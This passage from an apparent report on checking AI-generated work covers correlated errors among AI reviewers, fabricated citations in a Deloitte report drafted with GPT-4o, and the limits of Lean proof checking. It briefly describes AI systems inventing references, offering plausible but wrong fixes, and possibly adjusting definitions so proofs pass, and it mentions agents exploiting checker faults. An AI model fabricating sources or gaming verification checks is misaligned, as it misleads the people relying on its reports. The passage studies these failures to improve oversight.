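Checking also takes money and time when there are no errors to find. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI drafts of three companies' quarterly revenue, profit and margins, and could look up each line in the companies' filings. Having one model draft and another review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as using a single model. In one experiment, all 120 drafts were free of errors. The second model was a waste of money for this task, since a program can read the three figures straight from a filing.

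### Judging work that has no answer key

In all these tests, someone could establish whether the checker was right. That is much harder when the checker is judging how good a piece of work is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

People also disagree about the quality of research proposals, so most of the work went into finding proposals on which they agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53 per cent before the discussion, barely better than chance, and 68 per cent afterwards, counting only strong preferences. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs,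 with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, someone tossing a coin would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so even the best result is at the edge of the range expected from chance. Nearly all the other models were within that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests therefore doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement on this task.

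TASTE may understate what models can do. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues suspect that models shown two answers to the same question focus too much on how well each answer fits the question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also counts the researchers' preferences as correct, although nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

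However, the best model beats the expert baseline in *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about experiments with measurable results. So models aren't generally bad at judging research, though they seem to be bad at predicting expert opinion on questions that the experts can't settle either.

For the energy report, this suggests using models to check whether a tariff matches the regulator's decision, but not to certify that the investment case is persuasive. The figures for people suggest that market analysts may agree about the report's reasoning little more often than they would by chance. If so, that criterion would fail the test of reliability whether people or models applied it.

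### When both checkers miss the same error

A provider that doesn't trust one checker may add another. If each misses 20 per cent of wrong claims and their misses are independent, together they miss 4 per cent (0.20 × 0.20). But if the second misses 70 per cent of the wrong claims the first missed, together they miss 14 per cent (0.20 × 0.70), so the second check costs as much as the first but removes only 30 per cent of the remaining errors.

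Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong claims, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the share of errors that two independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the extra share that both miss because they tend to miss the same errors. The table shows the result for two checkers who each miss 20 per cent of errors.

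| Correlation between misses | Share of wrong claims both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 51% |
| 0.625 | 14% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Different models' errors are positively correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Dividing the nine votes by 1 + 8 × 0.39, the same correction used for samples of grouped claims, gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators had the equivalent of 5.8 by the same measure.

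When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time, so the models' unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. The panel did no better than its best member, apart from a 0.2-point difference that Kohli attributes to noise. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and people often disagree on the questions they were asked, so the exact figures may not apply to questions about tariffs and dates.

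Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and also between models from the same developer.

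Choosing a checker from a different developer may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. With one way of reading it, using two families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

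How often two checkers miss the same error depends only partly on the correlation between their misses. Each checker's own miss rate matters at least as much. Suppose a provider has two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors, with a correlation of 0.36, so both miss 9.8 per cent. It replaces one with a checker from another model family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26 but misses 30 per cent. Both now miss 10.8 per cent, so the more diverse pair is worse. Using different models is still reasonable, as the FRC suggests, but the provider should first ask how good each one is.

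Misses overlapped heavily even in Litvak's comparison, where pooling the 11 systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, but all 11 missed seven of the 100.

The larger difference is in how the studies combined the answers. Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it. The Colombian study took a vote among 15 models, which rejects a correct answer whenever most of the models are wrong. The vote scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who didn't already know the law couldn't tell which answer was right.

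Pooling several models is worthwhile for finding suspicious claims in the energy report, because a reviewer can check each flag against the source. It adds much less when the models vote on whether a claim is true. Pooling also gives the reviewer more to read. Litvak's 11 systems together produced about 360 comments per paper, many of them presumably duplicates.

### Invented references in a government report

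In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte Australia, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report, described in its title as an "assurance review", examined the system the government uses to penalize welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that a report cited a nonexistent book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. According to the Associated Press, Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report, including other nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

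The department posted a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors, but AI seems the most likely explanation. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

Looking up the references in Deloitte's report would have caught the fabricated ones, and few checks take less time. Ars Technica reported that only 127 of the original 141 references remained in the corrected version. If all 14 removed references were fabricated, someone who looked up 20 at random had about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. Looking up all 141 takes about 12 hours, which isn't much for a report that expensive. Deloitte should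 have checked them before releasing the report, and the department could have done so before accepting it.

A careful read-through would probably not have caught these errors. Rudge caught the book because he happened to know its supposed author, and very few readers would. The invented quotation was easier to check, since anyone can open the judgment and search for the words.

Rudge told The Guardian that in places Deloitte's corrections had replaced one fabricated reference with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claim hadn't been based on any particular evidence, which is a worse problem than a bad reference. Checking that references exist can't detect this, because a writer can find a real source afterwards that roughly fits. The reviewer also has to read the cited passage and check whether it supports the claim. The department's statement that the recommendations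 hadn't changed is therefore not very reassuring, since conclusions that stay the same when the evidence changes may not have depended on that evidence.

### A workable procedure

For the energy report, the provider could start by confirming that every cited source exists. A program can look up most of them in the records of publishers, courts and regulators, and a person can search for the rest. Another language model shouldn't be used to confirm sources from memory, because it may accept the same invented title. The provider could then trace each sampled claim to the passage that is supposed to support it. The reviewer should see the claim and the source but not the AI checker's verdict, at least until they have recorded their own.

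Figures need recomputing from the underlying data, preferably in a spreadsheet or an ordinary program. A spreadsheet formula can also be wrong, but probably not for the same reason as the model that produced the figures. A second language model is a poor substitute. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models answered 500 calculation questions, and the answer patterns of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.65. The FRC also notes that language models are often weak at computation unless they can use a tool for it.

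The provider can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose it adds 50 altered claims to the 299 genuine ones in the sample, without telling the reviewer which they are. This adds about four hours of checking. If the reviewer finds 40 of the 50, the best estimate is that they catch 80 per cent of such errors, and the true rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. The provider can then enlarge the sample to allow for the misses. It should plant the errors in a working copy and keep a list of them, so that none ends up in the fund's report.

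Planted errors have to resemble real ones. The errors in Litvak's first set were so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, and a provider would learn just as little by changing €4 billion to €400 billion. Copying mistakes from earlier AI drafts works better, and the set should include misleading quotations as well as wrong figures. Deletions are worth planting too, but the reviewer can only notice them if given the whole passage. A separate catch rate for each kind of error would be useful, but it takes more than one report to measure. If the reviewer finds 8 out of 10 misleading quotations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent.

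Another partial test for AI checkers needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "prices rose in 2025" and "prices did not rise in 2025", and have it judge each separately. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share an error. The test can't detect a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because a correct model also accepts one and rejects the other. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. Failing the test is a good reason to stop using a pair of checkers, but the test misses enough shared errors that passing it is only weak evidence that they are reliable.

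The provider also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool that looks for risky contracts is instructed to refer low-confidence cases to a person, and the audit firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts. Because this covers only the cases the tool flags, a claim should also go to a specialist when two checkers disagree, when nobody can find the source, or when the investment depends on the claim and the evidence is indirect. The specialist should reach a view before hearing the others' opinions and then discuss the differences, as the researchers did in TASTE.

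People also have to understand what it means when a tool gives no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed patients with an AI system that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an unflagged claim in the energy report, so the provider's software should mark unchecked claims differently from those it checked and found to be supported.

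## Mathematical proofs and software checked by computer

Checking a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language leaves much less risk than checking the energy report, because a computer program can check every step. This method, called formal verification, comes closer to certainty than any other, and it also works for some software. Its main weakness is that the program checks a statement written in code, and a person has to confirm that the code means what it is intended to mean.

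### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician would write only 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). In Lean, the author first states the theorem in code, using a definition of "even", and then writes the proof, usually as short instructions about which known results to apply. Lean expands these into a complete proof in which every step follows from a rule or an earlier theorem, such as the one that lets us take the 2 outside the brackets. A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof and rejects it if any step is missing or breaks a rule.

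Only Lean's kernel has to be correct, because it should reject a bad proof from any source. The part of Lean that expands the instructions can be faulty, and the author can be a language model that invents some of its steps. Even if inherent risk in the planning formula were 100 per cent, engagement risk would still be tiny, because detection risk is close to zero.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. New proofs can build on Lean's shared library, mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

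Computer-checked proofs would add little to the energy report, because mathematics can't establish whether a regulator approved a tariff. Lean could prove that the report's totals follow from its figures, but it's easier to check them in a spreadsheet.

### What users still have to trust

The kernel is itself a program and can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. His team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the fault. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated mistake in that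 program.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel let through, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence on the other side. A researcher at OpenAI had used AI to search the kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the search found. Because those mistakes came from a deliberate search, Paulson may still be right that a second checker has never caught a kernel error in ordinary use.

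As with AI reviewers, a second checker helps most when it fails in different places from the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel's design. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The danger that AI authors will exploit such faults seems mostly theoretical so far. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

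Users also have to trust the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics needs only Lean's three standard axioms. But an author can add others, including the theorem itself, and then "prove" the theorem in one line. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't finished. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals both added axioms and uses of "sorry".

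The kernel can check a library's proofs, which reduces how much users must trust the library, but it can't check whether the definitions are sensible. If a library defined "prime" so that 9 counted as prime, its theorems about primes could all have valid proofs and still mislead users. An imported library can also contain code that changes how Lean interprets a statement or tampers with the computer it runs on.

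The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. According to the reference, the user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and the person who wrote the statement.

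The largest proofs are also hard to run. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. The mathematician who made the attempt told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it run, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An assurance provider would be right to insist on seeing a proof run before making claims about it. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and says the current way of using outside checkers does not scale that far.

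### Whether the formal statement means what the theorem says

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but cannot detect that it differs from what the author meant.

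A mistake that makes the formal statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel is faulty. A mistake that makes the statement true and easy to prove is much more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) made one on purpose in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, using Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the sum of the primes to equal the even number, Karazoupis required the sum minus the even number to be 0. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 3 + 3 − 20 as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the altered statement for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof because it is valid for the statement as written, so checking it with another kernel would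 not have caught the mistake.

Such accidents don't seem to be rare. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files that support a small website's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

Lean code often proves less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and the Xena Project counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that it did. The formal check is still worth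 having. Three of the papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

An expert can read the Fermat statement in a minute, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. At one minute per line, reading those would take an expert about 93 hours. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable.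 A proof is weaker evidence when an AI system wrote both the definitions and the proof, because the system could have adjusted a definition until the proof went through.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, even if the paper's argument is flawed. But if the two proofs differ, the Lean check isn't evidence that the paper's argument is sound, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or build on it. A provider should therefore decide whether its subject matter is the theorem or the paper.

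Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical writing correctly in every case. A provider doesn't need such a program, because it has only one statement to confirm and can ask the author what an unclear word means.

### A scale for proofs

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, the information theorists Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan (2026) propose a way to grade how well an AI-assisted result has been verified. Each result gets one grade for its reasoning and another for any calculations it depends on.

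| Level | A: the reasoning | N: the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither human experts nor a proof assistant have completely checked the indispensable reasoning | The proof needs no calculations, or the authors used them only to explore |
| 1 | The authors, or qualified collaborators who helped develop the argument, have checked or reconstructed all of it | Ordinary computing, simulations or plots support the claim but don't prove it |
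| 2 | A qualified expert who took no part in producing the proof has checked the reasoning and its indispensable reductions | A rigorous calculation establishes a precisely stated, finite claim |
| 3 | A proof assistant has checked a formal version of the argument | Someone has independently reproduced the calculation, or a proof assistant has verified its checker and its connection to the theorem |

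A-0 is a warning, while N-0 may only mean that there was nothing to calculate. To reach A-1, authors must have checked the whole argument, not just accepted responsibility for the paper.

A calculation that is "rigorous" at N-2 does not use ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers and can make a false inequality appear true. It uses exact fractions, works through every case, or tracks a range that is sure to contain the true value. The range method might store 1/3 as "between 0.3333 and 0.3334" and widen the range as rounding errors accumulate.

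The reasoning and the calculations need separate grades because many computer-assisted proofs have two parts. The first, the reduction, is an argument that the theorem is true if a certain list of inequalities holds. The second is a computer's check of that list. If the reduction is wrong, even a perfect check does not prove the theorem. Tian and Narayanan therefore base the overall assessment on the weakest indispensable link. For example, if a provider gives the reduction a 90 per cent chance of being right and the calculation 99 per cent, and these chances are independent, the proof has an 89 per cent chance of being right. Improving the calculation to 99.99 per cent raises this only to 90 per cent. The rule is, if anything, slightly generous, because the chance of an error somewhere in the proof grows with each uncertain link. With three independent links at 90 per cent, the proof has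 only a 73 per cent chance of being right.

### Three graded results

A binary deletion channel removes each transmitted bit with some probability and leaves no gap where the bit was. If a sender transmits 101100 and the channel deletes the second and fifth bits, the receiver gets 1110 and can't tell where the missing bits were. The channel's capacity is the amount of information that each transmitted bit can reliably carry, and nobody has an exact formula for it. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds for every deletion probability. When the channel deletes half the bits, the capacity lies between about 0.115 and 0.130, so the midpoint is within 0.008 of the true value.

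Papailiopoulos posed the question and directed the work, while AI agents developed the arguments, ran the calculations, reviewed the proofs and drafted the paper. His programs use exact fractions to compare the bounds on 4,931 intervals that together cover every probability. Tian and Narayanan grade the calculations N-2. They infer a grade of A-0 for the reasoning, because Papailiopoulos wrote elsewhere that he did not fully understand the proof. The agents audited one another, but this doesn't count as a check by a human expert.

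Checking the calculations does not prove the theorems they rely on, as one of the simpler steps shows. Capacity divided by the share of bits that survive never rises as deletions become more common, which is a known theorem. A bound of 0.130 at a deletion probability of 0.5 therefore gives a bound of 0.130 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.104 at 0.6. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the answer bounds the capacity only because of the theorem. The proof also relies on new arguments, and no person has vouched for all of them, so Tian and Narayanan call the overall result provisional.

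Another AI-assisted paper, by Soysal, proves a bound that is better verified than Papailiopoulos's but looser. When the channel deletes at least 65 per cent of the bits, the capacity is at most a quarter of the share that survives. Tian and Narayanan grade the paper A-3/N-3. At a deletion probability of 0.7, Soysal's bound is 0.075, while Papailiopoulos's is about 0.067.

Vincent Tan's two papers on the Gaussian multiple-access channel are an example of A-1. They study how closely two senders sharing a noisy channel can approach its limits with messages of finite length. AI systems helped Tan explore strategies, formulate intermediate results and look for gaps. In each paper, he states that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version, a disclosure that Tian and Narayanan call unusually explicit. The proofs don't depend on calculations, so the second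 grade is N-0.

In the third case, someone sends a string of random bits through a channel that flips each with probability p, and may keep only one bit of information about the original string. Courtade and Kumar conjectured that no choice gives more information about the received string than keeping one of the original bits. If p is 11 per cent, the most that any choice can give is about half a bit. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem for strings of every length to one inequality with four parameters, then proves it partly by argument and partly by rigorous calculation over small regions of the possible values. AI systems did much of this work under the researchers' guidance. Lean has checked the whole proof, including the calculations, so the case is rated A-3/N-3, the top of both scales. The statement is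 also short, so a person can confirm it much more easily than that of the classification of finite simple groups.

Other researchers proved the same conjecture at about the same time. *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* (2026) contains one proof and lists five others, all from September 2026. Together, these proofs make it very unlikely that the conjecture is false, but as Tian and Narayanan point out, one proof doesn't verify the steps of another.

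Many papers disclose too little to be graded. Of the 24 results in Tian and Narayanan's comparison, nine have no grade for reasoning. Seven are at A-3, six at A-1 and one at A-0, and the last could be A-1 or A-2 because it isn't clear whether the experts who checked it were independent. A missing grade doesn't mean a proof is wrong or unchecked. Several authors accepted responsibility for their results without stating who checked what, and one more sentence in each paper might have made that clear. The sample is small and illustrative, and Tian graded a paper of his own (A-1/N-2), so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

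### How the scale compares with levels of assurance

The lower grades match the accountants' scale fairly well. A-0 and A-1 both correspond to no assurance. Tan's check was careful but falls under A-1, because he was checking his own work and the IAASB requires an independent provider. A-2 is the closest match to reasonable assurance, because an outside expert who checks all the indispensable reasoning and signs a conclusion on it has done roughly what the standard requires.

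The scale has no level for limited assurance. A referee who reads the main steps of a proof, finds nothing wrong and reports exactly that has done something useful, but the check covers too little of the proof for A-2.

The comparison fails at A-3, because A-2 depends on who checked the proof and A-3 depends on how it was checked. An author can reach A-3 by running Lean without any independent person looking at the work. This would be unacceptable for company accounts, but it matters much less for a formal proof, since anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can repeat the check. Independent review of the formal statement is still important, because an author who misunderstands a definition will probably misread it in the code as well.

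A proof can therefore have A-2 without A-3 or A-3 without A-2, so A-3 is not simply one step above A-2. OpenAI's October collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about what approximations computers can find efficiently. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but no human appeared to have understood it when Aaronson (2026) wrote about it the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for much of her career, found the text unclear and full of references whose purpose it didn't explain.

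Both Lean, a proof checker, and human experts have examined the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, announced in November 2026. The result shows that, on all but a small fraction of inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, which ran an Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too. Four researchers who had proved a special case that August read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter account for other experts.

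Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives these two reasons for believing the proof, although he had not yet understood it himself. Lean is far better than people at finding a missing step deep inside a long argument. The experts are better placed to notice an odd definition or a formal statement that is weaker than the conjecture, and they can explain why the result is true. By Tian and Narayanan's definitions, the proof seems to qualify for both A-2 and A-3, and a provider reporting on it should give both grades.

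Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that their scale has no separate grade for whether anyone has confirmed the formal statement. This is its most serious gap, because a careful formalization and Karazoupis's version of Goldbach could both be labelled A-3. A provider could close the gap by naming the person who read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

A provider also words its conclusion about a proof differently, because no error rate is tolerable in the indispensable steps. One wrong step in 10,000 can leave the theorem unproved, whereas the energy report can contain 20 wrong claims and still be good enough for the pension fund. A misprint in the proof's introduction, however, is immaterial.

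### Tests, review and formal verification of software

Programs are harder to verify than proofs because people seldom write down exactly what a program should do. Developers mostly rely on tests and reviews by colleagues.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and any requirement the tester forgot |
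| Human review | A competent person read the code, thought about its purpose and found no fault | Faults that look plausible, and effects on parts the reviewer didn't read |
| Formal verification | The program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers | Whether the specification is right and complete, and whether the compiler and hardware work |

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case in which the first two checks worked together. An engineer at this security company had written Vendetect, a program that looks for copied code. When it crashed, a user asked Anthropic's Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and submitted a long rewrite of it. The engineer found the explanation plausible, even though he had written the function himself, and the rewrite did stop the crash. But the program now produced no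 output, and its tests failed. Further work showed that the function was not at fault. The program had crashed because two of the user's files had names that differed only in capitalization, which the operating system couldn't handle.

The rewrite would have passed a test that checked only for crashes. The existing tests showed that something was wrong, but only a person investigating the original crash could discover that that function had not needed fixing.

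Tests are poor at catching errors that only rare inputs trigger. Trail of Bits asked three leading models, since superseded, to translate a tiny C program that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three gave the same obvious translation, which behaves differently from the original for one input, the largest number the C variable can hold (usually 2,147,483,647). Python returns the next number, while the C standard doesn't define what happens. A thousand random tests would have about one chance in 4.3 million of including that input. An experienced tester would try it deliberately, because programs often fail at the limits.

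Formal verification covers that input and every other, but somebody must first decide what the right answer is. Trail of Bits notes that the translation can't be exact unless the translator knows what the original programmer intended. Theorems pose the same problem. For the gas pipeline's emergency valve, a specification might require the program to send the "close" command whenever the measured pressure exceeds the limit. A proof would establish this for every possible reading, which even three million tests can't do. But if the specification doesn't state how quickly the program must send the command, a program that waits an hour could pass. The proof also doesn't cover a broken sensor or a valve that has rusted open.

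In 2026, after the faults in Lean's kernel came to light, Claude wrote a new proof checker called con-leche under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Claude also wrote a proof that the checker is consistent. Roughly, this means that con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the argument is itself consistent. De Moura says the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker.

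The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in the kernel could still, in principle, have let a mistake through. The compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also be faulty. To reduce this second risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same fault, so a proof that passes both versions is safer than one that passes either alone.

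A consistent checker isn't necessarily useful, since a program that rejected every proof would also be consistent. Con-leche's usefulness has been tested on real proofs. De Moura reports that it checks the whole of mathlib in about 100 seconds. It was soon used for a harder job, checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge published the proof in November 2026 and that Anthropic models had written it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Breitner recalls that people who rushed to check it turned to con-leche.

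The proof about con-leche also needs maintenance. Lean's developers are simplifying the logic of the official kernel, and whenever con-leche has to follow a change, Breitner must repair the proof as well.

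## Testing the system that produces the outputs

A proof about con-leche was possible because its developers could state exactly what it must never do. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that produces market reports, so to find out how reliable the system is, a provider has to examine how it was built and test its outputs. This approach is attractive when there are too many outputs to check each one. Checking every claim in a year of the consultancy's reports would take 50,000 hours.

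### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC describes how an audit firm can certify an AI tool, which means deciding that it works well enough for a stated use. A firm that certifies its own tools is doing internal quality control, so this isn't assurance in the IAASB's sense. But an independent provider could take the same steps with the consultancy's system.

The firm begins by defining the use to be certified. Broad definitions mean fewer certifications, but each needs more work. "Reports on European electricity markets, written from published sources" is narrow enough to test, whereas "market reports" would require the provider to test the system on markets as different as shipping and pet food.

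Next, the firm evaluates what goes into the tool. It can rarely examine the language model's training data, because developers may not share it. It can examine prompts written in advance, but not those that users will make up as they work. It can also check whether the tool's sources are complete, accurate and relevant, which can be very efficient. For example, if the consultancy's database of regulatory decisions is missing the last six months, every report may be out of date, and a provider would notice the gap much sooner in the database than in the reports.

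The firm then evaluates the design, checking whether the components and the order in which they work should consistently produce good output. Outside suppliers make many of the components and may not disclose how the components work. The FRC still allows firms to use a component without knowing how it works, but they may need to test it more.

The tests should cover ordinary cases, edge cases, diverse cases and known weaknesses. For the energy system, an ordinary case might be a report on Spanish electricity prices, and an edge case might be a country whose regulator has issued two conflicting decisions. Diverse cases matter because it is hard to predict where an opaque system will fail. To test a known weakness, the provider could request a report on a topic with almost no published sources and check whether the system invents sources. Testing components separately can also show which one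 is weakest.

The firm then decides how many deficiencies it can tolerate and how serious they can be. The FRC sets no number, because the acceptable level depends on how people will use the output and how thoroughly they will review it.

After certifying a tool, the firm may monitor its failures and recertify it after a set time or when an update materially changes its performance, its use changes, problems appear, or standards or policies change. Updates are probably the hardest of these to manage, since a supplier can change a model without the consultancy doing anything. The FRC therefore recommends controlling whether and how updates reach the tool.

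A firm can also release a tool to a few teams before fully certifying it. Those teams often do the traditional work in full as well, which is expensive but lets the firm compare the two results on real jobs.

### The board-minutes example

The FRC describes an imaginary firm with a tool for summarizing board minutes. The firm identifies that a summary could be deficient because it omits, distorts or invents information. Its main safeguard against invention is to split the minutes into segments with fixed identifiers and make the model cite a segment for everything it includes. The citations also make the summary quicker to check.

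To reduce omissions and distortions, the tool works in stages. It summarizes each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the minutes, and then combines the results. A supplier's late deliveries might seem trivial in any one meeting but important when they come up in five. The firm also chooses a model that can process the full set of minutes and allows summaries long enough to keep important details.

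Specialists write the prompts, and auditors who want to change one can consult a central technical team. The certification tests are more informative because auditors use the same prompts that the firm tested. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and in different sectors, and revises the prompts when it finds faults in early tests. It doesn't require perfect accuracy, since the auditor will also read the minutes.

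Even an accurate summary could do harm if an auditor took it for a complete account of the company's year and skipped other work. Better prompts wouldn't prevent this, so the firm deals with it through training.

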